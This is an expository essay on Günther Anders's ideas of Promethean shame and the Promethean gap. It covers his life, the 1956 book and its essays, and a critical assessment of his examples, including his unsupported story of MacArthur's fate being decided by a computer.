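# Promethean shame and the Promethean gap: Günther Anders on humans outdone by what they make

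## Günther Anders, his book and his two ideas

Günther Anders (1902–1992) was a German-born philosopher, journalist and campaigner against nuclear weapons. His main work, published in 1956, is about what technology does to the people who live with it. Two ideas are central to its argument. Promethean shame is his name for the inferiority people feel before the perfection of things humans have made. The Promethean gap is the growing distance between what people can produce and what they can imagine, feel and take responsibility for. Both names come from Prometheus, who in Greek myth stole fire from the gods and gave it to humans.

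### Life

Anders was born Günther Stern in Breslau, now Wrocław in Poland. His father, William Stern, was a psychologist now remembered mostly for the intelligence quotient. Anders took his doctorate at Freiburg in 1923 under Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, a philosophy based on close description of experience. His other teachers included Martin Heidegger and Ernst Cassirer, according to Christian Fuchs in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*. In 1929 he married a fellow student, Hannah Arendt, later a famous political theorist; they divorced in 1937. He tried for a university career in the early 1930s, failed, and wrote for a Berlin newspaper. Around that time he began to sign himself "Anders", which means "different".

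Anders fled to Paris after the Reichstag fire of February 1933 and reached the United States three years later, as the historian Jason Dawsey (2026) recounts in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*. There he lectured a little, reviewed books, looked after costumes and props in Hollywood, and worked in a factory. He drew on these jobs in his philosophy. The first essay of his main work opens with diary entries from California. In a note to the same essay, he writes that the phrase he heard most often as a worker there was "forget about it", which he took as an order to know no more than the job required.

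In 1950 he settled in Vienna. He turned down a professorship in Berlin, lived as a writer, and spent much of the next four decades campaigning against nuclear weapons. Some of that work appeared early in English. The psychologist Ernst Schraube's bibliography lists "Theses for the Atomic Age" (1962) and *Burning Conscience*, Anders's exchange of letters with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had taken part in the Hiroshima mission.

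### The book, its sequel and its translations

*Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956) is subtitled "On the Soul in the Age of the Second Industrial Revolution". Anders dedicated it to his father, William Stern, but used the dedication to disagree with him. Stern had hoped to rescue the "person" from a psychology that treated people as things. Anders answers that the way humans actually treat one another, not scientific treatment, turns persons into things, and that his father learned this only when the Nazis drove him out.

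Anders told a friend, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, that the book was "cobbled together", as Anna Pollman reports in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*. It looks that way, because it has four essays, several of them begun in exile, but Anders announces only three in the introduction.

- "On Promethean Shame" sets out the first of the two ideas.
- "The World as Phantom and Matrix" is about radio and television, which deliver a version of the world to people's homes. Anders thinks the audience ends up with images in place of experience, and that real events come to follow the needs of the broadcast.
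- "Being without Time" is a reading of Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*, in which two tramps wait for a man who never comes. Pollman calls it the odd one out, and says that Anders saw in the play a fable about human beings who have dropped out of history.
- "On the Bomb and the Roots of Our Apocalypse Blindness" asks why people who know that humanity could destroy itself show so little fear of it. "Apocalypse blindness" is Anders's name for this inability to grasp the possible end, and the Promethean gap is his main explanation.

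One question connects the essays. Anders says he wants to know what technology has done to people before they do anything with it, not what Washington or Moscow does with it.

Volume 2, published in 1980, carries the argument into the computer age. *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, in Political Theology, quotes one passage about a machine that produces more data in a second than a thousand people could use in a thousand hours. Anders planned a third volume but never published it. The two volumes had sold about 140,000 copies in German by the end of the century.

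Christopher John Müller translated the shame essay into English in *Prometheanism* (2016), alongside his own introduction to Anders's thought. His full translation of volume 1, the first in English, was published by the University of Minnesota Press in December 2025 as *The Obsolescence of the Human*. *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human*, a post on the blog Progressive Geographies, names Christian Dries as his fellow editor. Pollman thinks "obsolescence" suits present-day readers, though the literal word would be "antiquatedness", which is clumsy in English and old-fashioned even in German. But "obsolescence" loses some of the original meaning. A thing is obsolete when a better one has replaced it, whereas it is antiquated when it has failed to keep up with the times. This idea of lagging behind runs through everything Anders wrote about the gap.

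### The two ideas and the figure of Prometheus

Promethean shame first appears in a diary entry of 11 March 1942, where Anders defines it as shame at the humiliatingly high quality of the things we have made ourselves. The people he has in mind are ashamed of what they are, rather than of anything they did. They came into being through birth, which nobody calculated, and they wish they had been designed and made like the products they compare themselves with.

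The gap begins with a difference in speed. Because products change daily and people do not, people fall further and further out of step with their own world of products. Anders's usual example is the hydrogen bomb, which we can build even though we cannot adequately imagine what it would do. He explains this by treating a person as a set of faculties (making, imagining, feeling, taking responsibility) with different limits. Our ability to make things is in practice unlimited, while the other faculties have narrow limits.

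Anders deliberately named both ideas after Prometheus, the Titan whom Zeus punishes in Greek myth by chaining him to a rock, where an eagle tears at his liver. Writers from Goethe and Shelley to Sartre had for some 175 years recognised humanity in this rebel, who makes things with his own hands and owes nothing to anyone. (Dawsey finds it glaring that Anders leaves Marx off the list of admirers.) In Anders's version, Prometheus has won "too triumphantly". Faced with the perfection of his own work, he loses his pride and asks, "who am I anyway?"

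Anders then rewrites the features of the myth. The modern Prometheus refuses to honour himself, whereas Goethe's refuses to honour Zeus. He still suffers laceration, but he now inflicts it on himself instead of suffering it at the hands of a god. He is punishing himself for being backward and for the disgrace of having been born.

Dawsey calls this Prometheus a purely tragic figure and locates the tragedy in a rift between his divine and human sides. That fits the essay on the bomb, where Anders describes people after 1945 as "the first Titans". They hold a power of destruction that used to belong to God or nature, but they still imagine and feel as ordinary humans do. Anders writes that the new Titan desperately wants to be human again, unlike Faust, who longed to be more than finite. The text is also tragic because the damage comes from success. A Prometheus who had failed would have nothing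 to be ashamed of and nothing to fall behind. Volume 2 adds that the name is ironic, since it means "he who thinks ahead" and the makers of the bomb cannot adequately do that.

### What "Gefälle" means

The German term for the gap is *prometheisches Gefälle*. *Gefälle* is an everyday word for a drop in level, such as the fall of a river or the slope of a road, and by extension for a difference in wages or power between two groups. Translators have not settled on an English equivalent. Müller uses "gradient", Dawsey uses both "gradient" and "gap", Fuchs uses "gap", and Pollman prefers "discrepancy".

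The choice of word affects how readers picture the claim. "Gap" suggests a hole with two fixed edges, whereas Anders describes movement, with one faculty ahead and another lagging behind. He describes each person as a loose column of creatures of different ages, marching at different speeds, with the body last. "Gradient" conveys the idea of levels and allows for several. "Discrepancy" conveys the mismatch but not which side is ahead. "Gap" is the plainest of the three, and Anders himself sometimes uses *Kluft*, or chasm. It works well enough if readers remember that the gap widens and that there is more than one. Anders credits Marxism with identifying one case, the lag of a society's ideas behind its economic conditions, but thinks it missed the rest.

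### A being without a fixed nature

The gap depends on human limits, which is surprising because Anders began his career by denying that human beings have a fixed nature. He set out this view in lectures around 1929, and a version appeared in French in 1936 as "Pathologie de la liberté" ("The Pathology of Freedom"). Hunter Bolin (2024), in *Unworldliness*, describes this view as a "negative anthropology", one that defines human beings by something they lack.

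Anders compares how closely plants, animals and humans are tied to a world. A plant stays rooted in its place. An animal can move about, but it is born fitted to a world that contains everything it needs, and a migrating bird knows its route without having learned it. Humans have weak instincts and are not fitted to a world in this way. They come to know their surroundings only afterwards, through experience, and they can picture what is absent. So they build a second world on top of the one they find, and can always rebuild it. For Anders, being free means being bound to nothing in particular, which he considered more a pathology than a privilege. Bolin reads this argument as a challenge to Heidegger, who had described human existence as "being-in-the-world", whereas Anders held that humans start out as strangers to the world.

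By 1956 he had turned against this theory. In a long endnote to the shame essay he says that his talk of a free and undefinable being had obscured the fact that things were becoming the adaptable party and people the rigid one. Comparing humans with animals had made his definition look plausible, but he now finds the comparison poor for two reasons. First, it sets one species against thousands of very different ones as if they formed a single block. He mentions a fable about ants whose universities divide the living world into plants, animals and ants. Second, it compares people with bees and chimpanzees, when modern people live among light-bulb factories and radio sets, and next to those a human being looks anything but free.

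Much of the early view seems to survive, judging by the introduction. Anders still holds that human production has no built-in limit, but he adds that the producer is limited by a certain type of body and by an imagination and a capacity for feeling that stretch only so far. He compares man to someone who designs stage sets and props with great freedom but soon reaches a limit when he has to transform himself as an actor. The early theory described the set designer, and the gap appears once the actor is considered too.

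### Philosophy from occasions, and exaggeration

Anders called his method *Gelegenheitsphilosophie*, "occasional philosophy", and admitted that it looks like a cross between metaphysics and journalism. He starts from something specific and disturbing in the present, such as a television set or a man's behaviour at an exhibition, and moves to basic questions about what a person is. He imagines a purist objecting that philosophy deals with the universal, so a philosophy of television is a contradiction in terms. He replies that nobody can spend a life staring at "the whole", that everyone who philosophises has to address something in particular, and that no philosopher has ever justified a line between topics that are general enough and topics that are too specific. He cares as little about whether the result counts as philosophy as about whether a tomato counts as a fruit, so long as it is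 nourishing.

His second warning to the reader, which has larger consequences, is that some of his descriptions will sound exaggerated because they are. He argues that certain phenomena are invisible to the naked eye, so we must either enlarge them, as microscopes and telescopes do, or give up knowing about them. The changes he wants to describe are hard to see because they are unfinished. People's inner lives have not caught up with their products, so the new feelings are only partly formed, and some never form at all. He therefore projects where these changes are leading and describes people as if they were already there. He concedes that he may be passing off caricatures as portraits.

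The comparison with the microscope helps anyone who wants to test Anders's claims as fact, but it is a little too generous to him. A microscope has a known magnification, and a second observer can check the same slide under another instrument. Anders never says how much he has exaggerated, so many of his sentences can be read in two ways. "People are ashamed before their machines" may describe most people now, or it may describe the extreme form of a tendency that shows in a few of them. A survey that found most people untroubled would refute the first reading but not the second. Evidence could still count against the second, because a real tendency should leave traces, and one would expect more of them where the machines are better.

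Anders's reasoning is also circular. He justifies the exaggeration by the gap (the signs are faint because the soul lags behind), but the gap is one of the things he exaggerates. Taken strictly, this would let him count missing evidence in his own favour. Avoiding the circle requires evidence of the lag that does not depend on his descriptions, such as experiments on how people respond to large numbers of victims.

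Anders's own numbers are not based on measurement, and they vary. In one passage he writes that people can murder thousands, imagine perhaps ten dead and mourn one at most. Two pages later the number they can kill is tens of thousands, and in the introduction it is hundreds of thousands. A psychologist could still test the ordering behind these numbers, in which the power to kill grows most easily, imagination lags some way behind, and grief hardly grows at all.

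## Anders's case that people feel inferior to what they make

Anders bases his case for Promethean shame on a series of scenes and remarks, many of them American, and gives no numbers. From each scene or remark he infers what people think is wrong with them when they compare themselves with their products. The two faults that matter most to him are that the human body stays the same while devices improve, and that a person exists only once while a product comes in thousands of copies.

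### T. at the exhibition

In March 1942 Anders joined a guided tour of a technical exhibition in California with a man he calls T., who behaved so strangely that Anders soon stopped looking at the machines and watched him instead. Whenever one of the more complicated devices began to work, T. lowered his eyes and fell silent. He also hid his hands behind his back. To Anders it looked as if T. was ashamed of his hands, as heavy, clumsy, out-of-date tools that he had brought among such refined machines. T. said nothing during the whole tour and spoke again only long after the two had left.

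In his diary, Anders first wrote "as if he were ashamed" and then took back the "as if" because it seemed too timid. He thought T. looked up to the machines as his ancestors had looked up to people in authority, and could not bear to stand in front of them because he was imprecise.

Anders traces T.'s shame to the origin of his clumsiness. Engineers had calculated the machines on show down to the last detail, whereas T. had merely been born. On this reading, T. sees his basic flaw as *natum esse*, Latin for having been born. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Martin Heidegger and Günther Anders on Technology* (2019) uses the phrase "the Shame of Having Been Born" for this in a section heading. Anders plays on the old phrase "natural son", meaning an illegitimate child. T. wants to exist, but as a legitimate product. Any birth now counts as low birth, whoever the parents were, and the faulty body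 is its result.

The poem that opens the essay expresses the same wish. Its speaker addresses cogwheels and longs to be one of them, because then nobody would find out who his parents were, or that he once swam in the womb like a fish and came into the world as a bloody lump. Anders attributes the verses to the "industrial hymns" of Molussia, a country he made up, and credits himself only as the translator.

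Anders acknowledges that people have wanted to disown their birth before. Religious traditions tend to disown it on behalf of their founders, and he sees a last trace of this in the outrage at the theory of evolution. He also mentions Johann Gottlieb Fichte, the German philosopher who around 1800 described a self that "posits" itself. Anders takes this for the philosophy of the self-made man, who refuses to let noble birth confer rights or humble birth remove them. The self-made man insisted on owing himself only to himself, but T. would not mind owing himself to others. He is bothered that nobody made him at all, because he feels this puts him below everything that comes out of a factory.

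When Anders read the diary entries aloud, one listener objected that T. was just another case of reification, the turning of people into things. Anders replied that T. has the opposite problem, because he is ashamed of *not* being a thing. For that reason Anders dropped "thing-shame", the name he had first considered. He thinks reification has entered a new stage, in which people accept that things are superior and see their own failure to be things as a defect. T. is so used to this judgment that he no longer thinks it but feels it. Anders says that T. has "deserted" to the camp of the devices and despises himself as they would despise him if they could.

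Anders infers a lot from T.'s silence. He admits that T. never put his disappointment into words, so every step from the lowered eyes to the shame of having been born is Anders's own inference. Awe or boredom would explain the silence just as well. Anders was also staring at T. instead of the exhibits, and someone who notices this may well look at the floor and not know what to do with his hands.

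Anders's next example, make-up, is weaker. He writes that American girls would not dream of going out with "naked" fingernails, and that their nails are presentable only when they have the same dead, polished finish as the appliances their fingers handle. He concludes that "naked" now means unprocessed rather than unclothed, and that cosmetics no longer bring out the beauty of a living body, as ornament does, but give it the beauty of a manufactured article. But people stained their nails and painted their faces thousands of years before there were factories, and Anders's only evidence here for linking nail varnish to appliances is that both are shiny.

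### A body that cannot be revised

As a more explicit example, Anders cites an American air force instructor who told his cadets that the human being, measured against his tasks, was a "faulty construction". Anders took the remark from a book of reportage by the journalist Robert Jungk, published in English as *Tomorrow is already here* (Jungk, Waldman and Agar, 1954). For Anders, it does not matter whether the instructor was joking. Calling a person a bad construction assumes that he is a construction, and only someone who had already adopted the standpoint of the devices would think so.

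Anders concedes that machines beat people in strength, speed and precision. Writing in 1956, he adds that human thinking also compares poorly with that of "computing machines", and calls this beyond dispute. But he thinks the instructor has stopped worrying about this competition. The instructor sees the cadet as a component that has to fit into machinery other people have already built or designed, and finds that it has the wrong shape and can't be machined into the right one. Raw metal would be better because it has no shape yet, whereas you would have to melt down the human body before you could reuse it.

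Anders has the instructor argue that things are free and people are not, reversing the familiar consolation that living people can adapt while things are rigid. The world of products changes every day, by trial and error, and is always ready for a new task, while a rocket engineer's body is practically the same as a cave dweller's. This reversal made Anders give up his early theory of human freedom. In the instructor's version of the Greek myth, Icarus falls because he himself fails, not because the wax in his wings melts, and the wings would conquer the sky if he could throw himself off as ballast.

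Anders therefore calls modern man the "saboteur" of his own achievements and compares him to a lame father with brilliant children. The father cannot travel with them and is afraid of ruining their careers, so he sends servants in his place. The servants stand for the recording instruments that engineers build into rockets to report what people would have liked to see for themselves. But every instrument is one more device that people have to keep up with. They then build more devices to help, and fall further behind.

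In an endnote, Anders adds a case from the news. In May 1956, an American hydrogen bomb missed its target in a test by six kilometres after the pilot failed to operate a lever. According to Reuters, Thomas Power, who ran the US Air Force's research command, explained that such things can happen when you are dealing with human beings. Anders thinks Power was saying more than "to err is human" and was treating the person attached to the perfected device first of all as a source of error.

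This is better evidence than T.'s hands, because an official said it to the press and the words themselves express the attitude. But it is not evidence of shame. Power sounds as if he is making an excuse, and the instructor sounds as if he is joking. Anders supplies the feeling himself when he writes that the "shame of man" stands behind the instructor's phrase.

Anders's comparison is also flawed because it sets a single human body against the whole stream of products. A particular drill press is no more adaptable than a particular spine, and when the factory needs something else, it scraps the press and buys another. If the stream as a whole counts as flexible, the fair comparison is with people as a whole, who change their trades, training and institutions quite fast. Anders makes the mistake he mocked with the fable of the ants, only with one body and thousands of devices. He can still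 say that the body sets limits that no retraining removes, and that a pilot meets these limits sooner than a clerk does.

### Human engineering

Anders says that people who feel outdone in this way would most like to become parts of the apparatus. Since they cannot, they try to improve themselves for its sake, which he calls "human engineering." The experimenter exposes a body to conditions it can only just survive and looks for the point at which it is about to give way. He trains the body at that point until the strain becomes a habit, then moves the limit out a little further, "behind the back" of the body, and starts again. If a device requires an operator who can stand icing, he builds an icing chamber. He builds a low-pressure chamber for thin air and a centrifuge for acceleration.

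Anders insists that the experimenter is looking for places where the body's nature is still undecided and can be changed, not studying what the body is like. He also distinguishes the tests from medicine, which tries to restore a body to its normal state. He compares them to the initiation rites of tribal societies, in which the young become adults by suffering an ordeal. In the modern rite, the devices count as the adults, so people grow up by leaving their humanity behind.

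He also describes the change in economic terms. Industry had long since reversed the normal order of supply and demand by making the product first and then manufacturing the need for it. (In an endnote he calls this need the factory's "second product", made by the publicity department.) But the need was still the customer's. In human engineering the device has the need, and people try to offer themselves in an acceptable form. He sees a similar change in morality. A generation earlier, educators had taught that a gifted child's talents must have free rein. Anders thinks people now feel this duty towards gifted machines, and that some of the anger at protests against the hydrogen bomb comes from it, as though the protesters wanted to stunt a prodigy.

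The people who take part see nothing degrading in this. Older critics of industry had complained that working conditions used the worker, when he should have used them. The new type of person worries that there may be a limit to how far he can be used. He wants to consist of one skill, such as the right movement of the hand at a certain height and speed, and the rest of him is an unwanted but unavoidable by-product, like the heat of a light bulb. If someone asks what will become of him as a human being, he points vaguely over his shoulder and answers "his business", without knowing whose business it is or whether anyone is responsible for it.

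Anders objects that people change themselves to suit their devices and give up being their own measure. He finds this both arrogant and humble, because it takes some presumption to abase oneself so thoroughly. He does not object to tampering with nature as such. He says that no position is further from his own than the belief that things ought to stay as they are, and he points out that nature itself often produces mutations. Transhumanists, who want to improve the body by technology, therefore cannot dismiss him as a defender of nature.

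Air forces did train crews in low-pressure chambers and centrifuges, but shame may not have been the reason. A pilot who has never felt the effects of thin air may not notice them in time, and he can die as a result. Wanting to stay alive is reason enough to sit in a low-pressure chamber, and so is wanting to fly higher than enemy pilots.

The term "human engineering" is also awkward for Anders, because in American usage of the period it mostly meant fitting machines to people. During the Second World War, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated why bomber pilots who had just landed kept pulling up the wheels when they meant to raise the flaps. The two controls looked and felt alike, so he had their shapes changed to make them different. Anders imagines his instructor saying that we can hardly expect the devices to change on account of unreliable parts like us, but engineers were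 changing devices for that reason. Both kinds of adaptation were happening, but Anders describes only the fitting of people to machines, which suits his argument.

### No spare men

The second defect is that people perish. Products do too, but Anders argues that people decide how long a product will last, and often calculate its life so that they can sell the next one. He mentions firms that bought the patents for razor blades that would hardly ever wear out and kept the blades off the market. Nobody has calculated how long humans should live, and Anders thinks this is why people are ashamed of their mortality.

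The other difference is that a mass product gets a kind of afterlife. When a light bulb burns out, its owner screws in another of the same make, and the new one carries on where the old one stopped. Anders calls this "industrial reincarnation" and illustrates it with the Nazi book burning of 1933. When the library of Alexandria burned, the texts burned with it. The Nazis burned thousands of pages, but he says not a single page was lost, because each had hundreds or thousands of copies elsewhere. Writers whose books the Nazis burned are now in print again in vast numbers.

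Anders calls this "industrial Platonism". Plato taught that the things we see are imperfect copies of eternal Ideas. Anders observes that most things in a modern household really are copies of a model or blueprint, and that what happens to any one of them hardly matters while the model is still in production. Anyone with money can replace a broken piece with another copy, so it is lost for good only when the manufacturer drops the brand.

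This fits poorly with the first defect, where Anders had people envying products for changing every day, whereas here they envy them because the same product keeps coming back. But improvement puts an end to the brands, since a bulb lives on in its successors only until someone brings out a better one. No actual product has both virtues, so the perfect thing that people are supposed to feel inferior to combines the advantages of several. That may not be much of a problem for Anders, since people do envy combinations, such as one neighbour's house and another's health. But it does mean that he has listed the advantages of things in general, and still has to show that anyone minds lacking them.

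Anders uses a story to argue that people feel inferior to what they make. In the mid-1940s he visited a man in a Californian hospital who had no hope of recovery. The man said that there was not much to any of us, and when Anders asked what he meant, he answered, "Well... can they preserve us?" He meant the doctors, and was thinking of preserved fruit. Then he added that they had no "spare men" either. When Anders did not follow, the man explained that we have spare things for everything else, and Anders realised that he had modelled the phrase on spare tyres and spare bulbs. The man's last words were "Isn't it a shame?"

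Anders calls the feeling behind this the "malaise of uniqueness". Humanists had always praised each individual as irreplaceable, but the patient experiences being irreplaceable as a disadvantage. Anders considers the objection that people are now quite interchangeable, since millions eat the same things and do the same work. He accepts this from the point of view of the firm or the army, which can always find someone else. But it does not help the patient, because whoever replaces him at work will mean a different person by "I".

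Anders says he tells the story to prove that the emotion is literally shame, not shame in a metaphorical sense. The story doesn't prove this, because "Isn't it a shame?" is an English idiom that means "isn't it a pity?" Anders quotes the words in English inside a German text, then immediately writes of the man's disgrace, for which German has a different word from the one for pity. The patient's remark is evidence that he was sorry, but not that he was ashamed. It is still good evidence that a dying man in an industrial country might measure his life against tinned peaches and light bulbs, which is remarkable in itself.

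Anders extends his case from this one man to everybody by discussing photographs. He coins the word "iconomania" for the modern craving for images, and says no theory of the age can do without it. He imagines a reporter from another planet who has yet to meet anyone who doesn't own pictures of himself and his family. Anders thinks one of the most important reasons is that a photograph is a spare copy, which lets people exist many times over, as products do, at least in effigy. Film stars do this best, and he thinks we worship them for it. A star exists in thousands of prints, keeps smiling after her death like a nail varnish that is still on sale, and is younger in most of her pictures than she is in life.

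But a photograph of me is not another me in the way that a second bulb is another bulb, so the satisfaction is second-hand and some of the shame remains. Anders says that people want to be rid of the thought "there is only one of me". He adds that it would be untrue, or at least a "philosophical exaggeration", to say that everyone longs to exist in many copies. He sees the same pattern in the fear of death. We do not want to die, but we cannot even imagine wanting to live for millions of years.

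### General MacArthur and the "electric brain"

The essay mentions computing machines several times. Early on, Anders pictures a man seeing one at work for the first time. The man shakes his head and murmurs about what the machine can do, and in the English wording on the blog Desperado Philosophy, it "half gives him the creeps and half puts him to shame". Anders dismisses a spectator who would cry out in pride at what humans have built as an invented buffoon, though he invented the ashamed man too. The blogger finds the ashamed man's reaction a perceptive account of meeting generative AI.

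Anders takes a real example from the career of General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in the Korean War. According to Anders, MacArthur proposed measures that might have set off a third world war, and his superiors took the decision away from him. They wanted the final decision to be objective, and in his view only the output of objects now counts as objective, so they gave the question to an "electric brain" instead of deciding it themselves. They did this because MacArthur's brain was human, not because they had any special reason to doubt his intelligence.

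They fed the machine (Anders enjoys this engineers' verb) with data on the American and enemy economies. It could take only quantities, so they entered dead people and devastated countries as items of profit or loss, and nobody asked it whether the war would be just. Within seconds it calculated that the war would be a losing business and a catastrophe for the American economy. MacArthur's military career was over, and he became president of a company that made office machines. Anders suggests that MacArthur did this for revenge, since only there could he order such machines about, but admits that this part may be "philosophy fiction". In an endnote, Anders imagines the novel continuing with MacArthur finding that he cannot run a company without consulting the machines either.

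Anders agrees that the answer was a stroke of luck, perhaps for all mankind. He still calls the episode the most momentous defeat that humanity has ever inflicted on itself, because people put a question about their own survival to a thing and waited for its answer. A "yes" would have been no worse in this respect. When people do this, they stop regarding themselves as competent to decide, because they calculate so much worse than the machine, and they leave whatever cannot be calculated out of the decision. He adds that anyone who transfers another person's responsibility to a device also transfers his own. He did not think the case was a freak occurrence, and remarks that computing machines now take over responsibility while people stand by.

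The historical record does not support the story. Anders gives no source, and says only that MacArthur's proposals had been an open secret for years. The world did come close to nuclear war several times after China entered the Korean War, according to *Der Koreakrieg*, a text from the Landeszentrale für politische Bildung Thüringen, a German civic education agency. But President Truman himself dismissed MacArthur, on 11 April 1951, with the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The general wanted to carry the war into China and had publicly opposed the president's policy of keeping it limited. In the Senate hearings that followed, the administration's witnesses defended the decision on the kind of grounds that Anders says had been left out: the risk of Soviet intervention, the position of the allies, and the president's authority over his generals.

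Computers were also scarce. UNIVAC, one of the first that an American company offered for sale, only reached its first customer, the Census Bureau, in the spring of 1951. The US Air Force was already using an early machine in Washington for supply planning, so someone could conceivably have run figures on a wider war. But it cannot be confirmed that Truman or anyone else left the decision to such a machine, and everything known about the dismissal is evidence against it. Political Theology nevertheless relies on Anders to retell the episode as the point when people began outsourcing decisions about war.

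The ending, which sounds the most like fiction, is nearly correct. In 1952 MacArthur became chairman of the board of Remington Rand, which made typewriters and other office machines. The company had bought the makers of the UNIVAC computer two years earlier, a detail Anders would surely have used if he had known it.

Anders presents the case as the first time that humanity degraded itself in public, so he loses his precedent if there was no electric brain. His point about what a calculation leaves out does not depend on Korea. If people let a machine settle a question, and the machine can only weigh quantities, they have given up asking whether the action is morally right, whatever the answer turns out to be. But that argument is about responsibility, and the story would be weak evidence of shame even if it were true. Other people humiliate MacArthur by preferring the machine, and the only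 sign of how he felt is the job he took.

### From a few scenes to a whole age

Jungk's instructor, General Power and the man in the hospital show that by the middle of the century some people had begun to talk about human beings in the vocabulary of products, as constructions, sources of error and items with no spares. No philosopher had prompted them, and two of them were speaking from inside an organisation that depended on advanced machines. This makes it plausible that people were making the comparison Anders describes, at least in organisations like that.

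Anders has to assume that people are hurt by comparing themselves with what they make, and that it hurts because they were born rather than made, not because they are slow or might lose their jobs. Nobody in his examples mentions birth. That part of the theory comes from the diary and the poem, both of which he wrote himself.

Anders bases his claim that nearly everyone feels this way on the photographs, which he calls overwhelming testimony. They are poor evidence for it, because people carried painted miniatures and locks of hair long before they bought mass-produced goods such as light bulbs. These keepsakes were usually of someone they loved or had lost, and a photograph in a wallet is more often of a child than of its owner. If the craving for pictures came from envy of mass products, one would expect people to collect pictures mainly of themselves, and to do so most where factory goods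 are most plentiful. Anders does not check whether either is true.

Anders explains why people may never have noticed this shame. He says it arises between a person and a thing, so usually no one else sees it, and that people try to hide their shame, sometimes by acting as if nothing could embarrass them. This may be true of shame in general, but it lets him count both T.'s silence and MacArthur's taking charge of an office-machine company as signs of shame. Even if T. had chatted cheerfully throughout the exhibition, it would not have counted as evidence against Anders, who could have said T. was hiding his shame.

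## Whether the feeling is really shame

A reader could accept every scene Anders describes and still doubt that the feeling is shame. Anders calls this the most radical objection to his theory and leaves it until near the end of the essay. The objector accepts the expression that perfect products "put us to shame", but argues that nobody is literally ashamed in front of a drill press, because we feel shame only before someone whose gaze we fear, and devices have no eyes. Anders thinks he must work out what shame is before he can answer.

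### Anders's definition

For Anders, shame is a failed way of relating to oneself. An ashamed person finds both that he is a certain thing and that he is not, and can't settle which. So shame, unlike an act of remembering, never comes to an end. It turns into a confused state that keeps starting again. Grigenti, in *Günther Anders*, describes Promethean shame as a mood, but Anders expressly contrasts shame with a steady mood.

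Shame also needs an authority, someone or something before which one is ashamed. Anders calls this relation *coram*, Latin for "in the presence of". The ashamed person is aware of both his flaw and the authority, and he turns away from the authority so that it won't see him. Anders thinks Husserl's phenomenology had no room for this because it described the mind as always directed at something, like a hunter, when people are also hunted and then draw back into themselves.

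In Anders's full definition, a person who feels shame turns away from an authority and experiences himself as something that he "is not" but inescapably "is after all".

Anders's main example is a man with a hunched back. The man feels that he merely has the hump, but nobody can have a body without being that body, so he is also "the one with the hump". The authority before which he feels ashamed is a tribunal that decides what people ought to look like, and he belongs to it himself because he shares its standard. A moralist will tell him that he needn't be ashamed, since he can't help his back. Anders replies that the man has told himself this all his life, and that he is ashamed *because* he can't help it.

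Anders extends this to wrongdoing, arguing that someone who has done wrong is ashamed less of the deed than of being the person who did it. In an endnote he adds that people feel shame even when falsely accused, because in the eyes of others they really are the guilty one. Many psychologists now draw a similar line between shame, which concerns the whole self, and guilt, which concerns an act. This part of the theory is persuasive and does not depend on machines.

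### The "I" and the "It"

Anders explains the contradiction by a split within the person. As an "I", a person claims to be wholly free. Sooner or later he finds that he is also something he did not choose to be, which Anders calls the "It". Anders takes the word from Freud (*Es*, the id in English) but uses it more widely, for the body, sex, the species, the family and anything else a person receives as a kind of dowry. An ascetic who discovers that he still has a body can neither deny it nor accept it. For Anders, this helplessness is itself the shame. He thinks people treat sexual shame as the model for all shame because sex belongs to the species before it belongs to any individual.

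Anders then considers a case that doesn't fit this account. A stranger asks a small child its name, and the child hides in its mother's skirts. It isn't hiding its body, and it has never claimed to be a free individual. Anders concludes that shame can also work in reverse. The child has lived as part of its family, and the question forces it to act as a separate person, so the "It" is ashamed of having to be an "I". He sees the same shame in a speaker facing a crowd and in a foreigner abroad, and he suspects that this kind is older and more common.

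This saves the definition but makes it very loose. If people can be ashamed both of what they share with everyone and of what sets them apart, almost any embarrassment will fit the definition.

Anders says in an endnote that he first set out the theory in "Pathologie de la liberté", which appeared six years before the exhibition visit with T. Ursitti (2021), in *Promethean Shame as the Hidden Instrumentum Redemptionis Humanae*, quotes that essay's thesis that "artificiality is humanity's nature and its essence is instability". A creature like that might well be embarrassed to find that it has an origin it didn't choose. Anders may have thought of birth when T. looked at the floor only because he already had a theory of shame about one's origin.

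### The machine as a second "It", and jazz

Anders argues that industrial work gives people a second "It", in addition to the body and the species. A worker functions as part of a machine, and when he becomes aware of himself, he finds this part where he expected an "I". Anders calls it the "apparatus-It", a term that covers bureaucracies as well as machinery. He pictures the "I" squeezed between the two, with the apparatus moving closer every day, and he expects the apparatus to eventually swallow the body as well as the "I".

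He thinks this is already happening on the dance floor. Anders calls jazz "machine music" and hears in it a stamping press cutting an animal howl into equal pieces. He thinks the dancers are converting sexual energy into mechanical energy, though they seem to be giving in to sex. Their faces go blank or glassy, and he imagines a new "face-shame", the embarrassment of still having a face. He calls all this an industrial cult of Dionysus, the Greek god of wine and ecstasy. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to play jazz in a concert hall, and is not surprised that an audience in Vienna rioted when it had to sit and listen.

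Anders uses jazz to argue that people usually fail to become one with their machines. If they succeeded at work, he reasons, they would not need a ritual at night to make them feel that unity. He admits that this is a hint and not yet a proof, and it is a weak hint because it assumes that the dancers are trying to become machines, which is the point in dispute. He names no musician, band or dance. Swing also depends on playing slightly ahead of the beat or behind it, which a stamping press can't do, and by the time he published the essay, people had been sitting in clubs listening to bebop for ten years. He doubts the racist cliché that jazz is a "blood memory" of the jungle, but he replaces it with a cliché about factories and never considers what the players thought they were doing.

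### The worker who falls behind

The assembly line is a much better example. Anders had worked in a factory in California, and he describes the job in enough detail for a reader to check the steps.

Anders begins with a new worker learning to keep up with the conveyor belt. The worker has to concentrate as hard as he can to work without thinking, and he has to control himself so that he stops acting as himself. Anders considers the objection that a violinist also practises until the movements become automatic. He answers that the violinist makes the instrument part of his own body, whereas the worker has to make himself an organ of the machine.

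Once the worker has learned the job, he no longer notices himself. Anders says in an endnote that the repetitions even stop being boring, and that the end of the shift can surprise the worker as if he had just woken from a dreamless sleep. Then the belt runs too fast, or his mind wanders, or he wants to scratch an itch, and he misses his grip and the piece moves past him.

The worker becomes aware of himself only now, and he finds a failure. Anders contrasts him with the factory hand in Charlie Chaplin's *Modern Times*, who can't stop making the movements of his job after he leaves the line, and is horrified to find that he has become part of a machine. Anders thinks that figure is out of date, and that the worker of his own day is horrified to find that he is still a person.

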